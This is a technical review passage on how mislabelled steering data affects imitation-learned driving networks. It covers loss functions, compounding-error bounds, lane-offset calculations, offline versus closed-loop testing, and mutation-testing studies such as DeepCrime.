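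In a student project, *Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning* (Muratov, Mehar and colleagues, 2020), a network learned a steering bias from recordings of a person driving a small car indoors with a joystick. The car pulled to the left, so the driver kept making small corrections to the right, and most of the other labels were for driving straight. After training with squared error, the network gave nearly the same command for every image, straight ahead and slightly to the right, and the car went round in circles.

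If a network cannot tell its images apart, it gets the lowest squared error by always outputting the mean of the labels, and the driver's corrections had shifted that mean to the right. Mirroring removed this bias but also doubled the number of straight frames, many of which the group then had to discard. The corrections were appropriate because the car pulled left, so a network trained without the bias would no longer compensate for the pull. The group does not report that the car drove well after mirroring. Muratov and colleagues mainly blame a small dataset with too many straight frames, and the university closed before they could collect more data. The project was not a controlled test, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the corrections.

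### Absolute error and the median

Some engineers train with absolute error, |f(x) − y|, instead of squared error. The best output for each kind of image is then the median of its labels, the middle value when sorted. For the bends where 25% of the labels have the wrong sign, the mean is 0.01, but the median is still 0.02. The median stays at 0.02 until half the labels are wrong, then switches to −0.02.

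If the correct labels vary around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.002, the median moves slightly. The reversed labels fill the bottom quarter of the sorted list, so the median lies a third of the way up the correct labels, at about 0.0191. The network loses less than 5% of the command instead of half.

The median gives little protection against an offset that is small compared with the scatter. If a quarter of these labels are too large by 0.0005, the wrong labels overlap almost completely with the rest, and the median shifts by about a quarter of that amount, as the mean does. If every label has the same offset, the mean and the median both shift by the full amount.

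Experiments on images support the basic prediction. Lehtinen and colleagues replaced some pixels in their training pictures with random colours. The outputs of networks trained with squared error drifted towards grey, the average of the random colours, while networks trained with absolute error gave good results as long as fewer than half the pixels were random. In *Noise2Noise Revisited*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 5% of the target pixel values fully dark or fully bright. At a medium noise level, the squared-error network then did 1.04 decibels worse, which corresponds to a 27% higher mean squared error. The absolute-error network did only 0.07 decibels worse, which corresponds to an increase of about 2%.

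Training with absolute error did not beat training with squared error in every test. When Shang and colleagues applied networks trained on artificial noise to real smartphone pictures, the squared-error network did better by 0.62 decibels. The benefit of absolute error was small when Choi and colleagues predicted house prices in Boston from data with artificial outliers. With 20% outliers, the typical error rose from 3.26 to 7.16 after training with absolute error and from 3.22 to 7.51 after training with squared error. One plausible reason is that few houses are alike. A median can stay accurate when one of several labels is wrong, but not when there is only one label. A rare junction in a driving dataset could pose the same problem.

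Absolute error also has a drawback in steering. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* found that it pulled predictions towards zero, so the network predicted large steering angles poorly. The paper attributes this to the many small angles in the data. Squared error made the network more sensitive to large angles, but made its output unstable and less accurate for small angles. An engineer who switches to absolute error to guard against wrong labels in bends might therefore also make the network turn too little in bends where the labels are correct.

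### Networks that output several possible actions

Some networks output a probability for each of several steering ranges. If they are trained on ample data with cross-entropy, the usual loss for such outputs, each probability approaches the share of labels in that range for similar inputs. For the bends where 25% of the labels have reversed signs, the network would give a 75% probability to the correct right turn and 25% to an equally sharp left turn.

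The effect on steering depends on how the software picks a command from these probabilities:

- If it takes the most probable range, it steers correctly as long as the correct label is the most common one.
- If it draws a range at random according to the probabilities, it picks the wrong turn about a quarter of the time.
- If it averages the ranges, weighted by probability, it returns to the halved command.

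Random draws matter most when the car follows each one for a long time. A program that draws a new steering command ten times a second would switch between the two turns, and its average command would again be about half the correct one. If the program instead drew a whole path and followed it for several seconds, it could steer the wrong way for that long.

Picking the most probable range can also fail. When Muratov and colleagues divided steering into categories, their network still settled on straight ahead, the most common category. A network that can't tell bends from straight road will pick "straight" for both, because it is the most common label across the two combined.

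The network in *CARIL* outputs both a single steering value and probabilities for 11 steering ranges, and a set of rules uses the probabilities to correct the value. Delavari and colleagues designed these rules for uncertain situations, not for wrong labels, and applying them to the bends with reversed signs suggests that they would not help much. Suppose the correct steering value is 0.8 on the paper's scale from −1 to 1. With 25% of the signs reversed, the single value falls to 0.4, while the correct range is still the most probable, at 75%. The rules override the single value only when the highest probability is at least 90%. At 75%, they average random values drawn around 0.4, so the result stays near 0.4. With 5% of the signs reversed, the correct range has a probability of 95%, but the single value is 0.72, which falls in the same range as 0.8, so the rules leave it unchanged.

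A mixture density network outputs several bell curves, each with its own weight. In the curve-fitting test by Choi and colleagues, its error was 0.087 with 20% of the targets replaced, against 0.413 for the squared-error network. At 40%, its error was 0.565, worse than the squared-error network's 0.452, although most of the targets were still correct. Choi and colleagues found that under heavy noise the network often failed to give the largest weight to the curve that matched the correct data. In their simple driving simulator, the mixture density network collided in about half the runs even when all the demonstrations were careful, while the squared-error network had no collisions. These networks received four distances instead of camera images, but the result shows that an output designed for conflicting labels can perform worse than a squared-error network when the labels don't conflict.

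### Shared weights and memorised labels

The averaging formula assumes that the network learns each kind of image separately. In practice all kinds share the same weights, so the many straight frames can influence the output in bends. If the network did learn them separately, having few bends in the data would make its output there less certain but would not push it towards zero. Yet the fisheye-camera network was biased towards going straight when trained on the full dataset, and all the networks in the speed experiments by Tampuu and colleagues tended to steer too little. A network can steer too weakly even with perfect labels, so an output that is 20% too weak in bends does not prove that 10% of the signs are reversed.

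The formula can also fail in the opposite way, when a large network fits individual labels instead of averaging them. Choi and colleagues showed this with image classification, where the labels name the object in a picture. They gave random labels to a share of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some of these random labels were true by chance. When 82% of all the training labels were true, a standard network reproduced 99.97% of them, including nearly all the wrong ones, and its accuracy on new pictures was 81.93%. When 55% were true, it reproduced 99.82% of the training labels and its accuracy on new pictures was 54.97%.

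The network's accuracy on new pictures was almost equal to the share of training labels that were correct. A network that had learned only the most common label for each kind of picture would have done much better, since the correct label was still by far the most common. The network seems to have applied the wrong labels it memorised to similar new pictures about as often as they occurred in training.

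For steering, memorisation would make the errors less frequent but larger than averaging would. In the bend where 10% of the labels have their signs reversed, a network that averages the labels outputs 0.016 every time, an error of 0.004. A network that memorised each label and gave every new image the label of its closest match would be exactly right nine times in ten and wrong by 0.04 otherwise. Its average output would be the same, but its mean squared error would be ten times as large. Real networks probably fall between these extremes.

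Networks usually take time to memorise wrong labels. In one test with handwritten digits, Choi and colleagues shuffled 80% of the labels, and the network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 86.3% before falling to 76.9% by the end of training. It therefore matters how often training repeats each example. Naumann and colleagues went over their 16-hour driving dataset 20 times in training but over the 8,192-hour dataset only twice, which left less opportunity to memorise any single frame of the larger dataset.

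Driving data, however, has many near-duplicates. At ten frames a second, a ten-second clip with the wrong manoeuvre tag or a reversed sign in its labels gives the network 100 similar images with the same fault, or 200 exposures in two training passes. Splitting the frames at random can put the same fault in both the training and test sets, and the test then scores a memorised error as correct. Tampuu and colleagues avoided a random split in their speed experiments because frames recorded 50 milliseconds apart are nearly identical.

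## How do label errors show when the vehicle drives?

When a network steers the car, a learned error that lasts only a frame or two barely moves the car before the next outputs correct it. But one that persists carries the car to positions that the training data hardly covers, where the network's outputs become less reliable.

### Brief errors and lasting ones

A steering error changes the car's direction first and its position later. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at 20 metres per second and the network sets the steering ten times a second, with a curvature error of 0.004 per metre. One such output acts over 2 metres, turning the car by about half a degree and moving it sideways by 8 millimetres. After a second, the car is 8 centimetres off its line if the error changes sign at every output, but 80 centimetres off if the sign stays the same, even though the average size of the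 error is identical.

In NVIDIA's road tests, the path that PilotNet predicted sometimes jumped from side to side between frames. The car still drove reasonably well because it acted as a low-pass filter, following slow changes and damping fast ones, but overall performance suffered. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had traced the jitter to mislabelled training data. When they removed the bad labels, the path became steadier and the performance metrics improved. They don't say how many labels were wrong or how large the improvement was.

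A network that had memorised some of the wrong labels would likely predict a jittery path, since two nearly identical frames could resemble training images with different labels. A network that averages its labels would instead predict a steady path in slightly the wrong place. That error moves the car further than jitter does, and it is harder to notice for a passenger or for a runtime monitor that looks for sudden jumps.

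### The compounding-error bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied how much damage a cloned network's errors can do over a whole drive. Suppose that the drive consists of T decisions, that each decision costs between 0 and 1, and that the network departs from the expert's action with probability ε on images from the expert's own driving. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

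J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the total loss can grow with the square of the number of decisions, T. If the car has probability ε of making an error at each decision, its first error comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the car is completely lost from then on, it incurs a loss on each of the T − t + 1 decisions from t onward.

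In a one-minute drive with 1,200 decisions and an error rate of one in 10,000, a car that recovered from each error at once would make 0.12 wrong decisions on average, while a car that never recovered would make about 69. Doubling the drive to two minutes would double the first figure to 0.24 and nearly quadruple the second to about 266.

The bound describes the worst case, in which nothing brings the car back after its first error. It also counts each action as either matching the expert driver's or not, but steering is continuous, and almost every output differs a little from the driver's. Someone therefore has to choose how large a difference counts as an error, and smaller differences can still add up.

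The bound does not account for wrong labels, because ε measures the network's disagreement with the expert it copies. If every label has the same wrong zero point, a network that reproduces the labels perfectly has an ε of zero against them. The bound then guarantees only that the network will drive no worse than a driver who actually steered as the labels record.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* later examined whether the T² growth comes from behaviour cloning or from the problem itself. Suppose there are |S| distinct situations and N recorded drives of T steps each. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, behaviour cloning falls short of the expert by at most about |S|T²/N. Even methods that ask the expert for new labels during training cannot improve on this bound in the worst case.

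*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) obtained a tighter result for networks that output a probability for each action and train with log loss, which is another name for cross-entropy. It compares whole drives instead of single decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the network's drives and the expert's, which is zero when both produce the same drives with the same probabilities. Π is the set of driving rules that training can choose from, and n is the number of recorded drives. The length of the drive does not appear in the formula, so if each decision has a cost of at most 1, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert's rule is in Π and Π does not grow with T.

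Steering networks often output a single continuous value. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that, with continuous actions, the error during execution can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert and the machine's dynamics are both smooth and stable. This result applies to learners that output a smooth average action with simple noise around it. If the dynamics can be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the exponential growth.

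These are constructed worst cases, and ordinary lane keeping can go much better. Kieto reports that the CARLA network drove on an empty road for hours without a collision, even though it made 72,000 decisions an hour. Kieto observed this but did not measure it under controlled conditions. The training data contained no artificially shifted images, but each recording started up to 25 centimetres off the lane centre and up to 3 degrees off its direction, so the network had some examples of recovery.

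### Where the car settles in a bend

A car that steers back towards its lane does not keep drifting away from it, but wrong labels can still hold it off centre. The bend in the earlier example has a radius of 50 metres, so its curvature κ is 0.02 per metre. The car's distance from the lane centre, e, is positive towards the outside of the bend. A correctly trained network turns harder the further out the car is, so it commands a curvature of κ + k·e.

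The two-second rule that Bojarski and colleagues used for shifted images gives an estimate of k. Moving e metres sideways over a distance of d metres takes an extra curvature of 2e/d², by the rough formula from the first section. At 5 metres per second the car covers 10 metres in two seconds, so k is 2/10², or 0.02 per square metre.

Now suppose that wrong labels multiply every command by a factor a, so that the network outputs a(κ + k·e). When the car enters the bend in the middle of its lane, the command is too weak and the car drifts outwards. The command grows with the drift until it matches the curvature of the bend, and there the car settles:

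a(κ + k·e) = κ, so e = κ(1 − a)/(a·k)

If 10% of the labels have the wrong sign, a is 0.8 and the car settles 0.25 metres outside the centre. If 25% do, a is 0.5 and the car settles 1 metre outside. The offset grows faster than the share of wrong labels because those labels also weaken the correction. If the fault affected only the driver's part of the label, not the calculated correction, the command would be a·κ + k·e and the offsets would be 0.2 and 0.5 metres.

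The offset also depends on speed. At 10 metres per second the car covers 20 metres in two seconds, so the same rule gives a k of only 0.005, and each offset is four times as large.

| Share of labels with reversed sign | a | Offset at 5 m/s | Offset at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.11 m | 0.44 m |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.25 m | 1.0 m |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |

A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres free on either side. An offset of 0.25 metres keeps the car well inside the lane and would be hard to tell from ordinary driving. The precision scores that Bojarski and colleagues gave in 2020 correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) distance from the lane centre of 34 centimetres for human drivers and 20 centimetres for PilotNet in simulation. An offset of 1 metre puts the side of the car 20 centimetres over the line.

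The network also has few training images at that distance. If the drivers' drift and NVIDIA's random shifts follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations of 20 and 40 centimetres, only about one image in 40 shows the car a metre or more from the centre. The network may correct less there than the formula assumes, and the car would then end up even farther from the centre. The 4-metre figure in the table therefore means only that the car leaves its lane.

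The formula gives only the car's final position. A network that responded only to the sideways offset would let the car swing out to twice the final distance and back again. Real networks also respond to the car's direction, which damps the swing. NVIDIA used rotated images to teach its network this response. Nobody seems to have checked the calculated offsets by training a network on reversed labels and measuring where the car settles.

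### A constant offset and a delay

If every label is too large by b, the network outputs κ + b + k·e. The car then settles b/k metres to one side, on both straight roads and bends. For an error of 0.001 per metre, the two-second rule gives an offset of 5 centimetres at 5 metres per second, 20 centimetres at 10 and 80 centimetres at 20. An error in the steering zero that causes no trouble in town could therefore use up the whole free margin on a fast road.

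These figures apply when the correction suits the car's speed. A network that receives only images may be unable to infer the speed, and it then learns an average correction for all the speeds in the data. The offset from a wrong zero point would then be about the same at every speed.

A delay in the labels mainly affects the start and end of a bend. If the labels lag by 0.2 seconds and the car enters the 50-metre bend at 10 metres per second, it drives straight on for 2 metres. It is then only 4 centimetres outside its path, but it points 2.3 degrees too far outwards, so every further metre takes it another 4 centimetres out until the steering corrects its direction.

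In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well driving networks cope with errors in direction. In simulation, they rotated the car on the spot as it entered junction turns that the network normally completed. When they rotated it 4 degrees towards the outside of the turn, WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 turns and the two other networks failed none. Those two networks failed 3 of 17 and 5 of 27 turns when the car was rotated 4 degrees towards the inside. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs.

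A car that starts a turn late ends up pointing too far outwards. In a junction turn with a radius of 12 metres, taken at 5 metres per second, a delay of 0.17 seconds is enough to cause a heading error of 4 degrees. When Gao and colleagues made a car follow a wrong plan for half a second inside a junction, it ended up 3 to 6 degrees off course and at most 10 centimetres out of place. The experiment involved no wrong labels, but it suggests that even a brief error can matter at the entry to a sharp turn.

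### NVIDIA's networks that drove well only in simulation

A closed-loop test can also hide a problem with labels if the simulator has the same weakness as the training data. NVIDIA's team discovered this in mid-2019. Its simulator at the time, the Augmented Resimulator, also worked by warping recorded video. The main score was the average distance driven between failures, where a failure meant a wheel touching the edge of the lane. As the team added data and adjusted the networks, this score kept rising, but the real car became less stable.

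The first clue came from the lane-change recordings that had ended up in the test by mistake. Networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes on these recordings because they were following the human driver's path instead of the lane.

The warping software made this possible because its flat-ground assumption distorted lampposts and other upright objects whenever the simulated car was away from the recorded path. The software that made the shifted training images distorted them in the same way. At the time, the label was the path the human had driven, so the label for a shifted image always led back to where the distortion disappeared. A network could therefore reproduce its labels by steering to reduce the distortion, without using the lane markings. This also worked in the simulator, but a real camera produces no such distortion. The team found the same behaviour even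 with artificial images of a perfectly flat world, which suggests that the networks also used traces of the warping too small for people to see.

To measure the effect, the team drove along the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, once near the left edge of a lane and once near the right edge of the same lane. It then ran each network in simulations built from the two recordings. A network that follows the lane should drive in the middle both times, while one that follows the distortion should drift towards the human's path. The team calculated

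score = ½ |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%

where y_L and y_R are the simulated car's average distances from the lane centre in the two runs, ȳ is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. If the human drove 1 metre to either side and the network drifted half a metre each time, the score is 50%. Subtracting ȳ removes any constant bias, so a network that always drives 30 centimetres too far left scores 0%. A low score therefore does not prove that a network drives well.

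Networks trained on the human's path and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%. Bojarski and colleagues then switched to labels that followed the lane centre, and scores fell below 5%. The human drivers had wandered around the centre, so the distortion no longer indicated where the label lay. They report that the new networks drove very well on the road, but they give no figures for the road tests and do not say how many networks they compared.

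The old labels accurately recorded where the car had gone, so a search for errors would have found nothing to remove. They caused harm only when combined with the warped images. The case is good evidence that the choice of label can change how a car drives, but it does not show what happens when some labels are wrong.

### Do offline tests reveal wrong labels?

Offline tests are cheaper than driving, so it would help if they revealed the same faults. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* is still the largest comparison of the two for networks that steer from images. It covers 45 networks trained in CARLA on between 0.2 and 80 hours of driving, with different cameras, loss functions and network sizes. The researchers tested each network at several points in its training, offline and on sets of 25 drives to a destination. They then calculated the correlation between steering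 error and the share of drives completed in an unfamiliar town, using the half of the results with the lowest offline error.

The correlation between mean squared error and success had a strength of only 0.39, out of a maximum of 1, when the test recordings came from a single forward camera. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when they included two side cameras. These recordings show how a network responds when its view differs from the expert's usual one, as happens when the vehicle drifts.

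The choice of error measure also mattered. With the single camera, mean absolute error reached 0.61, and a measure that only checked whether the network steered left, right or straight reached 0.65. The researchers expected a sum of errors over successive frames to do better, because independent errors only make a car weave a little, while a lasting bias makes it crash. The sum brought no improvement, possibly because a recording cannot show whether the network would have steered back.

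In one study, two networks with similar offline errors drove very differently. One, trained with squared error and a single camera, crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The other, trained with absolute error and three cameras, completed most of its drives. The study shows that offline error predicts driving poorly. It does not show how well offline error detects wrong labels, because all the labels came from the simulator's expert.

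Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and closed-loop tests scenario by scenario. They ran each of three public steering networks, trained on Udacity's recordings, through 90 scenarios in a commercial simulator, with varied roads, weather and traffic. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

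| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and closed-loop tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios. In total, the cars failed 224 times in closed loop, and the offline test revealed only 74 of those failures. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The two cases that failed only offline were close to the limits, and Haq and colleagues think the cars would also have failed in closed loop on a longer road.

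Some of the disagreement may come from the 2.5-degree limit. Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that takes a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. That distance is for a car driving in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But an ordinary car whose front wheels stay turned 2.5 degrees too far follows a curve and ends up about 4 metres off. The limit may have been too lenient, although they say that halving it would not change their conclusion.

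They also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the offline test would be enough. No rule predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71% accuracy. In this study, a large offline error was a reliable warning of poor driving, but a small error was only weak evidence that the vehicle would drive well.

Low offline error doesn't guarantee good driving in real cars either. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* warns that a network trained without corrective labels can have a lower offline error than one trained with them and still fail to drive a real car. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) explains that mean squared error is a poor guide to performance on the road because it gives no way to trace how individual, possibly small, errors lead to a failure.

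### Test sets with the same fault

An offline test is even less useful when its labels have the same fault as the training labels. On the 50-metre bend with 25% of the label signs reversed, for example, a network trained with squared error learns to output 0.01 instead of 0.02. The table compares this network with one that steers correctly.

| Error measure and test labels | Network that outputs 0.01 | Network that outputs 0.02 |
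|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, correct labels | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Mean squared error, 25% reversed | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Mean absolute error, correct labels | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, 25% reversed | 0.015 | 0.01 |

When some test labels are faulty, squared error gives the better score to the network that turns half as much as it should, so an engineer who relied on it would choose the worse driver. Absolute error still ranks the two networks correctly because most of the labels are right. But it doesn't help when a wrong zero point shifts every label. A network that has copied the offset then has zero error on either measure, while a network that steers correctly appears to be wrong everywhere.

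Delays can stay hidden in the same way. One of Kieto's offline measures counts the frames between the start of a turn in the recording and the start of the network's turn. If all the labels lag by 0.2 seconds, a network that copies the lag shows no delay, while one that turns on time appears four frames early.

Training and test data can easily share a fault because they often come from the same cars and software. For straight driving and each direction of turn, Kieto used the first 70% of each recording's frames for training and the rest for validation. A steering sensor that was inaccurate for a whole recording would therefore affect both sets. Putting each recording entirely in one set would not help if the same car made them all.

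A test set with independently checked labels avoids the problem, but an overall average can still hide a fault in rare situations. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* tested three networks on real dashboard videos, where they had to choose whether to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. Their overall accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 83.3%, but their accuracy in turns ranged from 32.4% to 50.7%. Scoring each manoeuvre separately would make a fault confined to sharp bends much easier to see.

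In a closed-loop test, engineers can judge the car's position in the lane without steering labels, as NVIDIA's team did. But by 2020, people were marking the lane edges for both the test recordings and the training path. If they consistently placed one edge too far out, the network would learn the mistake and the simulator would not flag it. A drive on a real road could reveal the mistake, but the drive alone would not show that the labels caused it.

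### Closed-loop studies from 2025 and 2026

No closed-loop driving study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the share of wrong steering labels. The closest experiment, in *PAVE*, flipped labels used to rate a robot's practice attempts and left the human demonstrations unchanged. Flipping the first 10% of labels lowered the score on the benchmark mentioned earlier by 3.2 points, and flipping the next 10% lowered it by only another 1.1. On a second benchmark, success fell from 45.2 to 42.4 and then to 41.1. The first 10% seems to do more harm than the second, although the second drop is not much larger than the error margins of 0.7 to 1.0. *PAVE* cautions that the test does not guarantee robustness.

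Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Action Labels to Sets* that behaviour cloning is brittle when people's corrections are imprecise, because it treats every action label as an exact target. They argue that networks flexible enough to fit each label closely are particularly vulnerable. In the paper's tests on simulated and real robots, training towards a set of acceptable actions was much more robust to noisy corrections and stayed competitive when the corrections were accurate.

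*Improving While Deployed* (2026) trained a driving network on recordings in which people had taken over from the system, often imperfectly. A second network scored the recorded path against alternatives, and the better path became the label. The full method succeeded in 81.48% of 594 simulated scenarios. Replacing many imperfect labels did not guarantee better driving. When the scoring network learned without direct information about which paths were desirable, it replaced 39.81% of the recorded paths, but the success rate was only 77.16%.

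A recorded path can also become a wrong label when engineers attach it to a situation the driver was never in. *Lao Siji* (2026) let openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driving software, drive in scenes reconstructed from real recordings and trained it further on the results. Once the car leaves the human's path, the recording no longer matches its position, its timing or the traffic around it, so the method takes only the car's sideways position in the lane from the recording. Versions that also copied the human's speed or path had more failures that were the car's own fault, although their overall scores did not clearly change. Longer offline training gave the lowest offline error among comparable versions but added the most at-fault failures.

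Gao and colleagues found a similar gap between offline and closed-loop results when they tested six published driving models on 269 turns from three simulators. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a test of four-second plans, each made from a recorded frame. On NAVSIM's turns, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded. When the same models had to drive through turns in the simulators, they passed only 9% to 68% of them, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the passing rule was less strict.

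The team then trained openpilot's lane-keeping model to make turns. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate in one of three simulators from 19% to 51%. A second stage added images from the model's own driving, each labelled with a path back to the line the human drove. It also added rules for controlling speed, and the pass rate rose to 76%. Without these recovery labels, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators, while removing the speed rules made no clear difference to the turns.

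Accurate recovery labels did not always help. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off course in training and labelled the way back. The resulting model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them. But it did no better on turns without a push, and in one simulator it did worse. The model had learned to rely on the planned route it receives as an input, and in another simulator that route lies metres away from the lane at corners. The model had driven 12 turns there cleanly before the extra training. Afterwards, it managed only 2 of them with the simulator's route, but 11 with an accurate one.

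## Are label faults worse than other training faults?

Experiments have not shown that wrong labels do more harm than other training faults. In the most detailed test on a steering network, changed labels spoiled far fewer of its outputs than a badly chosen loss function did. The main argument for worrying more about labels is that wrong ones are hard to notice.

### How mutation testing works

Programmers use mutation testing to check how well their tests catch faults. They deliberately break a program, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, and run the tests. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak. A mutation operator is a rule for injecting one kind of fault, and the faulty program is called a mutant. A test that reveals the fault "kills" the mutant.

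For a neural network, an operator might change a fifth of the training labels or halve the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Engineers then retrain the network and compare its test score with the original's. A single comparison is not enough because training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on identical data can score differently.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, therefore trained the original network 20 times and each mutant 20 times. Their rule has two conditions for a kill. The difference between the two groups of scores must be statistically significant (p < 0.05), and its effect size must be at least 0.5. They measured effect size with Cohen's d:

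d = difference between the mean scores / spread of scores between training runs

With 20 networks in each group, a simple comparison of means becomes significant only when d reaches about 0.64, so significance is usually the stricter condition. For a steering network with a mean squared error of 0.014, if retraining alone makes that error vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, a fault has to raise it to about 0.0146 to count as killed. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the fault has to raise it to about 0.0204. The rule measures a fault's effect relative to the variation between training runs, so a small fault in a network that trains consistently can pass while a larger fault in an erratic network fails.

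The operators came from three earlier studies of real faults, which drew on bug reports, programmers' questions on the website Stack Overflow and, in one case, interviews. Humbatova and Jahangirova reviewed this material and left out faults that crash the program, since any test would reveal those. They derived 35 operators from the rest, and the team built 24 of them into a tool, also called DeepCrime.

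The team tried the tool on five networks, which recognised handwritten digits, recognised speakers' voices, predicted film ratings, estimated the direction of a person's gaze and steered a simulated car. Twenty of the 24 operators suited at least one network. The team ran each of the 670 settings 20 times, for a total of 13,400 trainings.

When an operator has a dose, such as the percentage of labels to change, the tool searches for the mildest dose it can detect. It starts with the strongest dose, then tries the midpoint of the range. If the mutant at the midpoint is killed, it searches the milder half next, and otherwise the stronger half. For percentages, it stops once the remaining range is no wider than five percentage points.

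### Label changes in a steering network

In the Udacity case study, the team applied the label operator to the steering network, which learned from 9,792 images of a road in a driving simulator. The operator works on categories, so the tool sorted the steering values into three bins: more than one standard deviation to the left, more than one to the right, and everything in between. By default, the operator relabels a percentage of the images in the most common bin, normally the middle one in driving data, with a different label chosen at random.

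The table shows the main results for this network, with the mildest detectable dose in the middle column. Humbatova and colleagues state this dose for changed labels, and the other doses follow from their scores and search ranges.

| Fault | Share of the tested range killed | Mildest detectable dose | Images spoiled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | 81% | 18.75% of the most common bin | 6.1% |
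| Removed data | 87% | about 12% of the images | 7.2% |
| Added copies with wrong labels | 97% | about 3% | 13.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 56% | a cut of about 44% | 9.8% |
| Shorter training | 88% | about 44 passes instead of 50 | 10.8% |
| Different loss function | 75% | no dose | 65.4% |
| Different optimiser | 33% | no dose | 34.5% |

The last column comes closest to measuring severity. An image counts as spoiled if the original network's output was within 0.3 of the correct steering value and the mutant's was not. By this measure, changed labels did the least damage of all the detectable faults. Eight of the nine mutants that spoiled over 90% of the images had a different loss function, and the ninth had a different optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to adjust the weights.

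The tool's noise operator was not applicable to the steering network. On the two networks where it was applicable, it scored 56% (digits) and 50% (gaze), while changed labels scored 97% and 88%. Across the four networks that did not steer, changed labels scored between 88% and 97%, removed data between 75% and 97%, a different loss between 50% and 100%, and a lower learning rate between 0% and 81%. Changed labels were therefore among the most reliably detectable faults, although they affected few images.

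The 6.1% figure probably understates what wrong labels can do to steering. The original network's typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.12, and an output had to be off by two and a half times that much to count as spoiled. A network that steered 0.1 too far to the right in every image would produce few spoiled outputs, but the car would run off centre.

The injected errors may also have been harmless. If the operator moves about as many straight-road images to the left bin as to the right, the wrong labels largely cancel out, and a network trained with squared error still learns to drive roughly straight. The labels in sharp bends stay correct. Labels with a reversed sign instead weaken the steering that the network learns for every bend, and they don't affect straight roads.

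The operator in the third row of the table also creates a label fault. It copies images from one of the two largest bins and gives the copies the label of the other, so the network is trained on the same picture with two different labels. This fault was detectable at a lower dose than any other data fault and spoiled twice as many images as changed labels did. Label faults therefore rank in different places.

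### Relabelling against deleting

An earlier study allows a fairer comparison between wrong and missing data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) tested 20 mutation operators that other researchers had proposed. They used two networks for handwritten digits, two for small CIFAR-10 photographs and one for steering, trained on 4,411 images from the Udacity simulator. For faults with a random element, such as changed labels, they trained 25 mutants at each dose. They tried doses of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75%, then smaller steps up to 100%. They required an effect size of only 0.2.

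The table gives the lowest dose at which each fault became detectable.

| Fault | Digits, network 1 | Digits, network 2 | Photos, network 1 | Photos, network 2 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change labels in one class at random | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Change labels in one class to a chosen value | 10% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Delete images from one class | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
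| Delete images from the whole dataset | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| Add noise to images | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The faults in the first and third rows affect the same class and are measured in the same unit, so their doses can be compared. In all five networks, relabelling was detectable at a lower dose than deletion. The averaging formula from earlier explains why. Deleting a quarter of the images of a straight road barely changes the mean of their labels, but mislabelling that quarter shifts it.

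The gap also appears at higher doses. Jahangirova and Tonella call a fault trivial when even their weakest test set reveals it. For steering, that set could have as few as 55 images. Changed labels became trivial at a dose of 50%, noisy images at 75%, images deleted from one class at 80% and images deleted from the whole dataset at 90%.

For the steering network, however, a killed mutant steers differently from the original but not necessarily worse, because the researchers compared its outputs with the original's, not with the correct commands. Their statistical model also seems to compare average outputs. A fault that weakened left and right turns equally would barely change that average and could go undetected.

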